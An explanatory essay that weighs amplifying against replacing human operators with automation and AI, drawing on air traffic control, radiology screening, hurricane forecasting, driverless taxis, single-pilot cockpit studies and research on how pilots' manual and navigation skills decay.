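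Klaus Christoffersen, Christopher Hunter and Kim Vicente compared the two kinds of display in *A Longitudinal Study of the Effects of Ecological Interface Design on Skill Acquisition* (1996). Six people ran a simulated plant almost every working day for six months, heating water in two tanks and supplying it at set rates. Three had a conventional display, which showed only the physical components, and three had an ecological display, which also showed the functional relations. With practice, both groups took about the same time on average to complete ordinary runs. But the conventional group was less consistent, and after more than five months its members still occasionally took about twice as long as usual. In later papers on the same experiment, the researchers found that the ecological display also helped people deal with faults.

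In those later papers, people who thought about what the ecological display showed came to understand the plant better, but someone who merely reacted to the patterns on the screen could end up with shallow knowledge. With only three people in each group, individual differences could easily distort such results. Still, it seems that a display can help operators understand the plant but doesn't ensure that they will.

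The method also depends on having laws to display. Conservation of mass constrains a tank much more tightly than any comparable law constrains an airspace, where traffic depends heavily on what pilots and controllers intend. If a learned model ran the plant, an ecological display could still show that water was going missing, but not what the model would do next.

### Predicting conflicts and staying in command

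Air traffic control software can display predictions and leave the decisions to the controller. The British air traffic service NATS brought the iFACTS tools into full use at its Swanwick centre in 2011, replacing paper strips. The software calculates where each aircraft will go over about the next 18 minutes, using its flight plan, its performance and the instructions the controller has entered. One display plots pairs of aircraft by how close they will come and how soon. Another shows which heights would bring an aircraft into conflict, so the controller can test a climb before approving it. The software also warns the controller when an aircraft departs from its instructions.

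A single set of tools can amplify one part of a controller's judgement and replace another. Controllers resolving a conflict with iFACTS work much like Engelbart's architect, proposing a move and letting the machine work out what would follow. But the software now also does much of the searching for conflicts that controllers used to do themselves. Jan-Gunnar Pedersen, then about to become chief executive of the Norwegian service Avinor ANS, wrote in HindSight that a new system there would give controllers a supervisory role in detecting conflicts, though people would still assess and resolve them. He warned that monitoring might leave controllers out of the loop and make it harder for them to recover from unforeseen situations.

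Managers can also use up the gains from amplification by increasing the workload. Hollnagel (2023) asks whether anyone can simultaneously meet the four targets of SESAR, the European programme to modernise air traffic management: three times the capacity, ten times the safety, half the cost and a tenth less environmental impact. If managers use a better tool to send more aircraft through each sector, controllers may keep all their skills and still be unable to handle the traffic when the tool fails.

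Charles Billings, a physician who studied aviation safety at NASA, gave a reason for keeping people in charge that holds however good the machines are. In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991), he argued that because pilots are responsible for the safety of their flights, they must be in command. This requires them to be actively involved, adequately informed and able to monitor the automation, which must therefore behave predictably. The automation should also monitor the pilots. The pilots should know what the automation is set to do, and the automation should have data on what the pilots intend.

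Billings's argument holds as long as society holds the pilot responsible for the flight, but it would no longer apply if the law made the manufacturer responsible instead. His principles also permit a good deal of automation. An autopilot can satisfy them if the pilots chose its task, can see what it is doing and know what it will do next. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has since made a similar point. According to Tong's summary, he treats human control and computer automation as two separate scales and urges designers to aim high on both. Tong's example is a digital camera that handles light sensing and image stabilisation while the photographer controls the picture. Predictability is probably the hardest of Billings's principles for opaque algorithms to meet, because operators may learn how a model usually behaves without being able to tell when it will behave differently.

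### Reading mammograms and forecasting hurricanes

Two recent successes of AI are difficult to classify. In one arm of a Swedish breast cancer screening trial with about 106,000 women, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual. In the other arm, an AI system first gave each mammogram a risk score. Most then went to one radiologist and those with the highest scores went to two, with the software marking suspicious areas. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in The Lancet in January 2026. Screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, against 73.8 per cent for two radiologists without it, and produced no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12 per cent less common with AI, although that difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent.

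The AI arguably amplifies the abilities of the radiologist who still reads the image, because it draws attention to things they might have missed. But it has also replaced the second reader for most women, and it determines who still gets two readers. The trial provides strong evidence that this combination of AI and radiologists finds more cancers than two unaided radiologists. It does not show how well radiologists would read without the AI after several years of using it.

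Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center relied on computer models long before they began using AI models in June 2025. They compare the models' predictions and issue an official forecast of a storm's path and strength. The news agency AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that the three-day forecasts of Google DeepMind's AI model are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. By giving forecasters better predictions to work with, the model amplifies their judgement, and it mostly displaces other software.

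However, the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry found in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) that DeepMind's model had predicted storms' paths better than the official forecasts in the season up to 6 September. Its advantage reached 30 per cent for forecasts five days ahead, and it predicted storm strength about as well as the official forecasts did. If that holds in later seasons, forecasters who adjust the model's track will on average make it worse. They might still be useful for catching the rare storm that the model gets badly wrong, which would hardly affect the average, or for deciding what to tell the public. But their job would then be to supervise the forecast, even if they were still officially responsible for making it.

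### Who forms the judgement first

These cases support the objection that nobody can draw a clear line between amplifying and replacing. Every tool that extends one ability takes over another task. A calculator amplifies an engineer's work by replacing the arithmetic. In 2019 FABEC, a group of European states that manage their airspace jointly, wanted to leave routine work to machines so that controllers could concentrate on what they do best. Hollnagel quotes this disapprovingly as a modern version of Fitts's question about which functions to give to machines. Yet Licklider, whom advocates of amplification claim as a founder, recommended almost the same division of labour.

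Advocates can reply with a simple test of who forms the judgement first, the operator or the machine. If operators reach a view before they see the machine's, they are still performing the function, and the machine extends it by checking their answer or working out its consequences. If the machine answers first, they are reviewing its judgement. The calculator passes because the engineer's judgement lies in choosing what to calculate. An ecological display passes easily because it offers no judgement. iFACTS passes when controllers resolve conflicts but largely fails when it detects the conflicts for them. The Swedish screening procedure fails because the AI scores the image before any radiologist sees it, and so does a hurricane forecast that begins with the model's track. Software that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy falls in between, because the doctor and the machine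 look at the same time.

Designers can build tools that support people's judgement instead of replacing it. Woods mentions programs from the early 1980s that critiqued a doctor's plan for a patient instead of proposing one. But he also saw drawbacks in having people solve a problem and then compare answers with a machine. The person and the machine would be doing the same work, when a combination of different abilities might be more reliable. A person who disagreed with the machine would also still have to decide whether to risk overruling it. The extra work takes time too. Swedish radiologists who had to record an opinion on every image before seeing the AI's score could not use that score to skip the second reading. And an operator who expects the machine to catch any mistake may put little effort into the first answer.

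## The case for handing the task to the machine

People who would hand the task to the machine can accept most of Bainbridge's diagnosis. Operators who only monitor lose skill, and some emergencies that practised operators would have handled will end badly. But if the machine prevents enough ordinary accidents, fewer people get hurt overall, and a death matters equally whether the accident was ordinary or unusual.

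### Adding up the harm

An invented example shows how the argument works. Suppose that operators working by hand have 10 routine accidents per million operations, and that automation cuts this to 2. Suppose also that one operation in a million turns into an emergency that the machine cannot handle. Practised operators deal successfully with 90 per cent of these emergencies, but operators who have spent years monitoring manage only 50 per cent. The expected number of accidents per million operations is then:

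By hand: 10 + (1 × 0.1) = 10.1

With automation: 2 + (1 × 0.5) = 2.5

The operators have become five times as likely to fail in an emergency, yet the total has fallen by about three-quarters.

This calculation treats all accidents as equally harmful. If a failed emergency does *h* times as much harm as a routine accident, the total harm is 10 + 0.1*h* by hand and 2 + 0.5*h* with automation. The two are equal when 0.4*h* = 8, so *h* = 20. Automation reduces total harm if a failed emergency is less than 20 times as harmful as a routine accident.

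In some industries, deaths can rise in a year when the accident rate falls. Most airline accidents kill nobody, while a few kill hundreds of people. According to the airline association IATA's figures in newmobility.news' *IATA Safety Report 2025* (2026), airlines had 51 accidents in 2025, eight of them fatal. The accident rate fell from 1.42 to 1.32 per million flights, but deaths rose from 244 to 394, mainly because of two crashes. One of them, the Air India crash at Ahmedabad, killed 241 people on board, more than 60 per cent of the year's total. These figures are not evidence about automation.

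The result also depends on how often emergencies happen. If they were ten times as common in the example, automation would do more harm overall once a failed emergency was more than twice as bad as a routine accident. Engineers can often estimate the frequency of a rare but foreseen fault, but nobody can do this with much confidence for the unanticipated situations that worry Hollnagel. His side needs an estimate too, because if such emergencies are rare enough, keeping people in charge to deal with them causes more deaths than it prevents.

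### Driverless cars and airliners

The clearest large-scale example of substitution is the driverless taxi, because it has no driver on board to take over. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that they had travelled 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were 95 per cent less common, with about 3 where human drivers would have had about 58. The reduction was greatest for collisions between vehicles at intersections. Rear-end collisions fell by only about half, but Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind by a careless driver.

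Waymo took the human crash rates from police and mileage records for the counties where it operates. It included only passenger vehicles and left out freeways, then gave more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. It also raised the human rate for injury crashes to account for the about 32 per cent that people do not report to the police. That correction favours Waymo, but without it the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction would still be about 74 per cent.

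The comparison does not adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night. Its human benchmark covers everyone on the road, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. This was a reasonable choice because Waymo wanted to measure its effect on the status quo, and it knows of no public data that would allow a similar comparison with taxi drivers. But airlines and air traffic services select, train and regularly test their operators, so driving much better than the average motorist does not show that a machine could outperform people like them.

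Waymo has a stake in the result, though it publishes its data and peer-reviewed journals have published its methods. eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* (2025) reports that the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin analysed nearly 100 million miles of Waymo's data and found 91 per cent fewer serious crashes. His analysis is a useful check on the calculations but not on the data. Waymo's cars have also performed badly in some unusual situations, but the totals already include any injury crashes that resulted.

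Airliners provide a longer record. Airbus sorts them into four generations, the latest beginning with its A320 in 1988. These aircraft have fly-by-wire controls, which send the pilot's commands through a computer, and flight envelope protection, software that helps prevent the pilot from, for example, slowing the aircraft until it stalls. According to Airbus' *Accident Rates*, this generation's rate of fatal accidents caused by loss of control in flight is 91 per cent lower than the previous generation's. Fourth-generation aircraft had made more than 293 million flights by the end of 2025, and had no fatal accident of this kind in the last decade.

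Airbus compares accidents per flight, which allows for differences in traffic, and looks at the type of accident that envelope protection is meant to prevent. But newer and older aircraft may also differ in who flies them, how well airlines maintain them and which airports they use, and a simple comparison of generations does not separate these effects from the software's. Airbus also has an interest in the result, because its own aircraft made 79 per cent of fourth-generation flights in 2025, according to its *Discover the Four Generations of Commercial Jet Aircraft in 360°*. Still, a 91 per cent difference is large enough that the software probably accounts for a good part of it.

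These airliners also had pilots, so their record is good evidence for software that limits what pilots can do, in the spirit of the 1951 proposal by Fitts and colleagues, but much weaker evidence for flying without pilots.

### When a supervisor adds little

Advocates of replacing operators can also cite the evidence that people monitor poorly. If people monitor badly, keeping them as monitors may be the worst arrangement, because they lose their skill anyway and everyone else relies on a check that is not really taking place.

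A better machine can lead to more accidents if its supervisor becomes less watchful. To use invented numbers, suppose a machine makes 100 dangerous errors per million operations and a wary supervisor catches 90 of them, leaving 10 accidents. An improved version makes only 20 errors, but the supervisor has learned to trust it and catches just 6, leaving 14 accidents. A later version makes only one error. The supervisor has stopped looking and misses it, but that still means only one accident.

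Some researchers call the complacency of people who supervise automated systems the control problem, and argue that telling them to pay more attention cannot solve it. Complacency affects experts as well as novices, and training does little to reduce it. They think a system should usually replace a person in safety-critical work only if it makes considerably fewer errors than a proficient human expert. Once a system is that dependable, its supervisor's complacency hardly matters. For example, drivers do not supervise an automatic gearbox, and this does not make them less safe.

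If a system is not yet good enough to take over a task, an organisation can wait for a better one. In some cases it can use a tool so obviously imperfect that people keep checking it, provided the tool gives them information they would not otherwise have. Or it can divide the task, automating only the parts that a machine does almost perfectly and giving the rest to people, who then have real work to do and can ignore the automated parts.

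New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which handles about two million injury claims a year, designed a system along these lines in 2018. The software could accept a simple claim but could not refuse one, and it passed complicated claims to staff. This ruled out the most harmful mistake, which was to turn down someone who deserved help. Air traffic control has no exact equivalent, because wrongly approving a climb can be much more dangerous than wrongly refusing it. Software there might approve a climb only when no other aircraft was anywhere near, and pass every other request to the controller.

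The standard of being better than an expert is hard to apply, because a machine may make fewer errors than an expert on average and still make some that any expert would catch. A human supervisor would then be useful, but only if there were a way to keep them alert. It is also difficult to establish that a system is dependable enough. Millions of drivers have tested automatic gearboxes in almost all the conditions in which they will be used, but nobody can run an equivalent test for unforeseen situations.

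### Skills that people no longer need

People have given up many skills without regretting it. Besides two pilots, long-haul airliners once carried a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer. Equipment took over most of the work of those three, and few airline pilots today could find their position from the stars. Keeping up such a skill takes training time that pilots could spend on something they are more likely to need.

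Pilots could safely give up navigating by the stars because, if their main navigation system fails, they can still use radio beacons on the ground or ask a controller which way to steer. It would be riskier to give up a skill that is the backup, such as landing an aircraft by hand when its automatic landing system fails.

European air traffic services have accepted part of this reasoning, at least in their plans. FABEC's 2019 strategy would leave routine work to machines, and a plan for EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre, which controls the upper airspace over the Benelux countries and north-west Germany, would automate the handling of basic traffic. In HindSight, Jan-Gunnar Pedersen of Avinor called the shift from controlling traffic to monitoring it as much a change of culture as of tools, and thought controllers would have to rely on their systems in a completely different way.

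Dividing traffic into basic and difficult flights would fit the advice about dividing tasks if controllers could ignore the basic ones. That may be hard, because all the aircraft share the same airspace. A basic flight becomes difficult when a thunderstorm blocks its route or a passenger has a heart attack, and the controller then has to take over an aircraft they have not been following. Controllers would also lose the easy traffic that now gives them much of their everyday practice.

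The rules regulators are writing are more cautious. The 2025 edition of the European ATM Master Plan sets objectives for modernising air traffic management over the next few decades. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has to adapt the regulations to it, and EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) gives a timetable. EASA expects to finish rules on alerts about possible collisions on runways and taxiways in 2028, and rules on more flexible airspace and better data links in 2030. None of these measures by itself removes the controller's job of separating aircraft. EASA is also preparing requirements for trustworthy AI, based on its guidance for the two lower of its three levels of AI, in which the software assists people or works with them.

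### One pilot at the controls

Regulators have looked much more closely at removing a person from the cockpit. Aircraft manufacturers proposed letting one pilot fly the cruise alone on long flights while the other slept, an arrangement known as extended minimum-crew operations. Airlines could then use fewer pilots on long-haul flights, which now often carry a third or fourth so that the crew can take turns resting. EASA's *Introduction of extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO)* gives the technical argument for considering the idea, which is that automation has made aircraft systems more resilient and gives pilots better support.

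EASA commissioned a study of whether this would be as safe as having two pilots at work. The study drew on earlier research, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and two experiments in realistic flight simulators. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) brought together the results and concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated".

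A second pilot can notice when the other becomes ill or confused, which is one of several things second pilots do that are hard to automate. In a 1971 experiment, pilots took a minute and a half on average to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could detect the same range of problems, partly because a pilot may not need to touch the controls for long periods during cruise. A colleague can notice sweating or an illogical action and ask whether something is wrong. Pilots would probably also refuse to wear the more intrusive sensors, such as those that record brain activity.

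Tiredness was another problem. In one of the simulator experiments, 80 per cent of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was at the controls, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. Waking the other pilot may not help immediately, since people can remain groggy for up to 35 minutes. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot may have only 15 seconds to wake up, realise what has happened and put on an oxygen mask.

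The second pilot also catches mistakes. In one simulated emergency, the pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport to divert to, and corrected this only after the other pilot came back and they went through the decision together. This was a single incident, but almost all participants in the experiment worried about losing these cross-checks.

Some of the evidence supported the proposal. Crews who had just cut short one pilot's rest dealt with an engine fire as well as other crews did, although that pilot had been awake for less than three minutes. Few people took part, so this result is not very reassuring. The manufacturers also gave the researchers few details of their systems in development. The study therefore shows that nobody has demonstrated equivalent safety with known technology, but it does not show that this is impossible.

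Regulators asked for equivalent safety, not the lowest total harm, but the proposal does not do well by either standard. In the invented example, automation was justified because it prevented eight routine accidents per million operations. Removing a pilot during cruise has no such benefit to offset the added risks. It might give pilots more chance to rest, but the researchers could not tell whether pilots would be less tired overall, and did not expect it to save money unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours.

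EASA had already postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). It is now concentrating on "smart cockpit" technology that would reduce pilots' workload and monitor their alertness. EASA wants this technology to prove its value on normal two-pilot flights before considering anything else. The pilots' union ALPA warned in its *RCO Update* (2025) that the pressure for smaller crews had not ended. *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* announced that the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) had joined ALPA's campaign in December 2026. The unions have jobs to protect, but their main safety arguments, that two pilots check each other's work and can take over from each other, match the study's findings.

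### Failures that happen together

Critics of the argument from total harm can reply that averages are misleading when failures are correlated, meaning that one cause makes many machines fail at once. Suppose that 50 air traffic control centres each lose their system on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, two or more centres will fail on the same day only about once every two years, and their neighbours can usually take some of the traffic. If all 50 centres run the same software with the same flaw, they may all fail together on one day in 1,000. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but when all the centres fail together, none of them can take another's traffic.

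Skill decay makes such a day worse, because the controllers at all 50 centres would have to take over at once while out of practice. Failures can also combine within a single aircraft. The simulator experiments for EASA suggested that a pilot flying alone could complete every recovery action after a complex failure only if an autopilot was still working. If a fault disabled the autopilot, that pilot would therefore urgently need the second pilot, who might be asleep.

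A good safety record offers limited protection against this kind of failure. Waymo's cars have driven 271 million miles, far more than any person could drive in a lifetime, but they run closely related software. If a condition they have not yet encountered would cause one car to make a mistake, it would probably cause the others to make it too. More miles on the same streets in the same weather would not reveal the problem.

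Human errors are correlated as well, though usually less tightly. Pilots trained from the same faulty manual will make the same mistake, and everyone is sleepier at four in the morning. A software maker can also correct a flaw in every machine at once, while people have to learn a lesson one by one. Neighbouring centres could reduce the risk of failing together by buying their systems from different suppliers. Correlated failures therefore do not refute the case for substitution, but they could easily push the harm of a rare event past the factor of 20 in the invented example.

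## Which skills fade when automation does the work: pilots and plant operators

Both sides of this dispute assume that operators lose skill when a machine does their work. How much that matters depends on which skills they lose. A pilot who no longer notices that the aircraft is in the wrong place is more worrying than one who lands a little less smoothly.

In the classic 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained two groups of pilots to fly on instruments in a simulator, one group for twice as long as the other, and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots' hand-eye skills, scanning the instruments and moving the controls, had held up well. Some measures of control were slightly worse, but never by enough to matter in flight. The pilots had forgotten much more of the procedures, which are sequences of actions that must be done in the right order. *The Retention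 of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) groups procedural skills with other cognitive skills, such as picturing where the aircraft is, doing mental arithmetic and recognising that something is abnormal.

There are several possible reasons why procedures fade faster than continuous tasks such as steering. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, mention that someone steering repeats the same small correction many times in each attempt, and so gets more practice. A continuous task may also be easier to remember as a whole. The difference may also be partly due to measurement, since a forgotten checklist step is plainly an error, while a pilot can drift slightly off altitude and return without anyone counting it as one.

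Arthur and colleagues combined 189 results from 53 articles on how skills decline when people stop using them. After more than a year without practice, performance had fallen by 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person would do worse than about 92 per cent of people fresh from training. Performance fell more on cognitive tasks than on physical ones, and more on tasks that demanded accuracy than on those that demanded speed. However, 88 per cent of the data came from laboratories, and people lost skill faster at artificial tasks such as mazes than at natural ones such as typing. The average may therefore overstate how quickly a working pilot forgets.

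A much larger review, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), pooled 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills that involve movement. Without practice, people lost half of the accuracy they had gained in training after about six and a half months, and half of the speed after about 13 months. An operator who is out of practice may therefore still act quickly and look competent while making more mistakes.

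Extra training delays the loss of skill, though perhaps not indefinitely. The American research organisation MITRE (2021) reviews an experiment in which 465 students practised a tracking task for either one hour or eight. Those who practised longer became better at it, but after two years without practice the two groups performed equally well. Airline pilots practise for far more than eight hours, so this result probably applies more to beginners than to professionals.

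People in these experiments stopped using the skill altogether, whereas airline pilots fly several times a month, watch the automation do the task, and can sometimes switch it off.

### Sixteen pilots without their automation

Casner and colleagues tested whether watching the automation is enough to maintain pilots' flying skills. They studied 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots from American airlines, who had flown 17,844 hours on average, in a full simulator at NASA. The pilots flew set routes at three levels of automation. At the first, the autopilot flew. At the second, the pilots moved the controls themselves but followed the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. At the third, they had neither aid and flew by hand using the basic instruments. All 16 had trained thoroughly in flying this way early in their careers, but only two still practised it even occasionally.

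The researchers recorded an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned height, or so far off course that the needle reached the end of its scale. Their results add up to errors on 34 of 336 assignments, or about 10 per cent, when pilots flew without the autopilot or flight director. Pilots did worst in the missed approach, in which they abandon a landing and climb away, straying from 12 of 32 assigned speeds, compared with 2 of 32 with the flight director. (The paper's text swaps these two conditions, but its table, used here, is more plausible.) Casner and colleagues concluded that hand-eye skills were largely intact, if a little rusty.

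Next the pilots had to navigate without the flight management computer, by tuning in radio beacons on the ground and using a chart to work out where the aircraft was and what to do next. None of the 16 ever practised this older method. All but one could tune the beacon, and all but one could fly to it, so they still knew how to work the equipment.

Their difficulties began after that. Four pilots failed to descend to a height they had just read out from the chart, and the average altitude error was more than 4,600 feet. Four did not set the right course for the final approach and passed at least two nautical miles to one side of the point where they should have abandoned the landing. Three went below the minimum height. Six did not fly the published heading as they climbed away. Only one pilot completed the exercise without any such error. Casner told the news service Inside Science that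 pilots flying this way have to build a picture and keep updating it, which he called "flat-out intellectual work".

Only one pilot in 16 made no navigation errors, but counting error-free pilots is a poor way to compare navigation with hand flying. Pilots made errors on 27 of 160 navigation tasks, about 17 per cent, which is worse than the 10 per cent for hand flying, but not hugely. Each pilot also had 21 hand-flying assignments. If those errors had fallen evenly and independently, the chance of a pilot making none would have been about 0.9²¹ ≈ 0.11, so only about two of the 16 would have flown by hand without error. The size of the errors is better evidence that navigation had suffered more. Pilots who strayed from their height while flying the arrival by hand were off by about 730 feet on average, whereas a pilot who misses a descent by thousands of feet has lost track of the flight.

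In the last part of the experiment, the researchers secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and then introduced three faults. The results below are counts out of 16 pilots.

| Fault | Remarked that something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's own altimeter lagged | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their height |
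| Pilot's own heading indicator was off | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
| Every airspeed reading was wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

The pilots almost always noticed the fault and remarked on it, but they often kept following the faulty instrument. All five who did not check the other altimeters strayed from their altitude, as did seven of the 11 who did check. When the airspeed readings failed, the cockpit had no correct reading to compare them with. At the first stall warning, 14 pilots lowered the nose, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots got at most two stall warnings, and the other half got between four and 13.

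Seven of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instruments in their airline's regular training, but they did no better than the rest on any of the three faults. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures, which would not teach pilots how to approach an unfamiliar one. If so, this weakens Hollnagel's hope that people can handle what nobody foresaw, because training for foreseen faults does not seem to build that ability. But if recent practice made no difference, the pilots may not have struggled because automation had let their skills fade. Sorting out contradictory instruments may have been hard for pilots of any generation.

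### Where the pilots' minds were

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task in hand, about the flight more generally, or about something else. They were thinking about something else 20 per cent of the time with the autopilot on, and 7 per cent of the time when they flew by hand without the flight director.

Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They also had more stall warnings during the airspeed failure, with a correlation of 0.76. Mind wandering was not linked to errors in hand flying.

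Casner and colleagues offer the attractive explanation that pilots keep their mental skills in use if they spend the time automation frees following the flight, but let them decay if they think about other things. If they are right, supervision can itself be practice, provided that the supervisor pays attention. That would soften Bainbridge's conclusion that monitoring undermines knowledge.

The evidence for this is thin, though. With only 16 pilots, the true correlation between mind wandering and navigation errors could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.1 and 0.8. The correlation also doesn't show that the pilots whose minds wandered had lost any skill. An easily distracted pilot may miss a turn because they are out of the loop that afternoon, even though their skill is intact. To distinguish lost skill from momentary distraction, researchers would have to make some pilots follow the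 automation closely for months and then compare them with pilots who had not.

### Precision depends on recent practice

Other researchers have found that hand flying does deteriorate. In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Flying the Needles* (2016), the German researchers Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann tested 126 randomly selected pilots from one European airline. Short-haul pilots, who flew the Airbus A320, had made about 16 landings each in the previous month. Long-haul pilots, who flew the larger A340, had made two or three. In the simulator, the autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before touchdown, in gusty wind and low cloud, and the pilots had to follow the landing beam by hand.

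The long-haul pilots strayed further from the beam than the short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying hours or years since flight school. The long-haul captains averaged nearly 15,000 hours, more than four times as many as the short-haul first officers, but this experience did not make up for their lack of recent landings.

*Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018) re-examines the same flights to see how the pilots handled the controls. Between 1,000 and 270 feet, where the airline's rules require a stable approach, the long-haul pilots' deviations were roughly twice as large. They also moved the stick more, and more often on both axes at once, although instructors recommend correcting one axis at a time on these aircraft. This is close to Bainbridge's prediction that out-of-practice operators would overcorrect like novices.

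Haslbeck and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is weakened by the long-haul pilots having also flown a different aircraft. Airbus designed the two types to handle alike, but the A340 is less agile and comes in to land about 17 knots faster, so the aircraft may explain some of the difference between the groups.

Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, avoided this problem by testing 66 pilots who all flew the Boeing 737 for the same British low-fare airline. They flew an approach and a missed approach with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or automatic throttle. An examiner rated 22 per cent of them as tolerable but notably weak. All of them had just passed their annual check in the same simulator, so they were probably in better form than usual.

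Pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the previous month held their speed more steadily (a correlation of 0.44, after allowing for total hours). Their career hours on older, less automated aircraft were unrelated to how accurately they held speed or course. Losing control of speed is worrying because an aircraft that gets too slow can stall.

Ebbatson, who published these results with colleagues in the journal *Ergonomics* in 2010, also argued that recent practice mattered more than career experience because it correlated with 12 measures of performance, while career experience correlated with six. That argument is weaker than it looks because his reported probabilities imply that he used a more lenient statistical test for recent practice. On the stricter test, recent practice correlates with only five measures, and he tried more than 70, so a few correlations would be expected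 by chance. The result for speed passes the stricter test by a wide margin.

Pilots at Ebbatson's airline could also choose, to some extent, when to switch off the autopilot, so those who were already good at flying by hand may have done it more often. This is much less of a problem in the Airbus experiment, because long-haul pilots make few landings even if they want to fly by hand. Ebbatson's pilots, unlike those in the Airbus experiment, all flew the same type of aircraft. Since the two experiments have different weaknesses but both link recent practice to precision, recent practice probably does make pilots more precise.

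Lack of practice does not affect everyone equally. In a related experiment with 57 Airbus pilots, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues found large differences among those who had little practice. An airline that looked only at average performance would miss the pilots who most needed help.

### Why the experiments seem to disagree

Casner and colleagues found hand-flying skills largely intact, while Haslbeck and Ebbatson found that they suffer without practice. The findings differ mostly because the studies used different standards. Casner counted only large deviations as errors, while Haslbeck measured every small departure from the guidance beam. A long-haul pilot can fly half as precisely as a short-haul colleague and still make no error by Casner's standard. Pilots can thus lose considerable precision before they become unsafe in an ordinary approach, though the loss may matter in a bad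 crosswind with an engine out.

The same skill can look poor when judged against a stricter standard. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?* describes a study in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation. They performed all five below the US standard for an airline pilot's certificate, yet they believed they were still highly skilled. If pilots misjudge their skills like this, an airline cannot rely on asking them to find out who needs practice.

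Mental skills may fade faster because of what they are or because pilots practise them less, and it is harder to tell which. In Casner's group, 11 of 16 pilots at least sometimes flew by hand with the flight director on, but none ever navigated without the computer, so the skill that held up better was also the one they had used more. The 1971 experiment is more informative because its pilots practised neither skill for four months and still lost more of their skill at procedures than at control. Together with the review by Arthur and colleagues, this makes it likely that the kind of skill itself matters. Modern automation widens the difference, because it takes over almost all navigation but leaves pilots at least some hand flying.

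### From cockpits to control rooms

Much less is known about plant operators. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, looked for evidence that people who work with automation perform worse without it. They cite tests from aviation and medicine, but only rules from nuclear power, such as the requirement that licensed reactor operators work a minimum number of shifts each quarter. Such rules suggest that regulators worry about skill decay, but they are not measurements of it.

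The findings about pilots can serve as a rough guide to plant operators. Starting up a plant after a long shutdown takes many steps in a fixed order, perhaps only once every year or two, and people forget such procedures within months. Adjusting a flow by hand to keep a level steady is more like flying along a radio beam, and operators who seldom do it would probably become clumsy before they lost the ability. Bainbridge worried that operators would lose both manual skill and knowledge of the process. If plants resemble cockpits, the loss of knowledge is more serious.

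Plant control rooms may not closely resemble cockpits. Many industrial processes change over minutes or hours, so operators have time to open a manual, and a well-written procedure can greatly reduce how much they need to remember. But they still have to work out which procedure applies, or recognise that none does. The pilots also had a chart in front of them, but four of them read a height from it and then failed to descend.

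The comparison with pilots is even looser for air traffic controllers, who have no equivalent of hand flying. The North Atlantic controllers who now look less far ahead than they did with paper strips may be losing the habit of planning. Planning is a cognitive skill, and so one of the more fragile ones, but tests of pilots cannot show how large any loss is.

### Did these people ever have the skill?

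A skill has decayed only if the person was once better at it. Neither Casner nor Haslbeck tested the same pilots before and after years of using automation, and neither had a comparison group that had never used it. Casner's pilots had trained in the old methods, but nobody knows how many of them would have followed a faulty altimeter 20 years earlier.

Puentes, in *The Manual Flight Skill of Modern Airline Pilots*, examined incident reports from unstable approaches that pilots had flown by hand, and found no significant difference between pilots with traditional cockpits and pilots with advanced ones. This is weak evidence that automation does no harm, because pilots file such reports voluntarily, and a count of reports does not show how often each group flew by hand without incident.

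Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, collected 73 cases from 2010 to 2024 in which airliners went out of control in flight. In 41 of them, or 56 per cent, accident reports cited poor manual flying, late recognition of the aircraft's state or wrong control inputs. These errors don't necessarily show that pilots had lost skill, because a startled pilot can make a wrong control input without having forgotten how to fly. Leonidov concedes that the effect of lost skill on accident rates is difficult to isolate. His figures also leave out the accidents that automation prevented.

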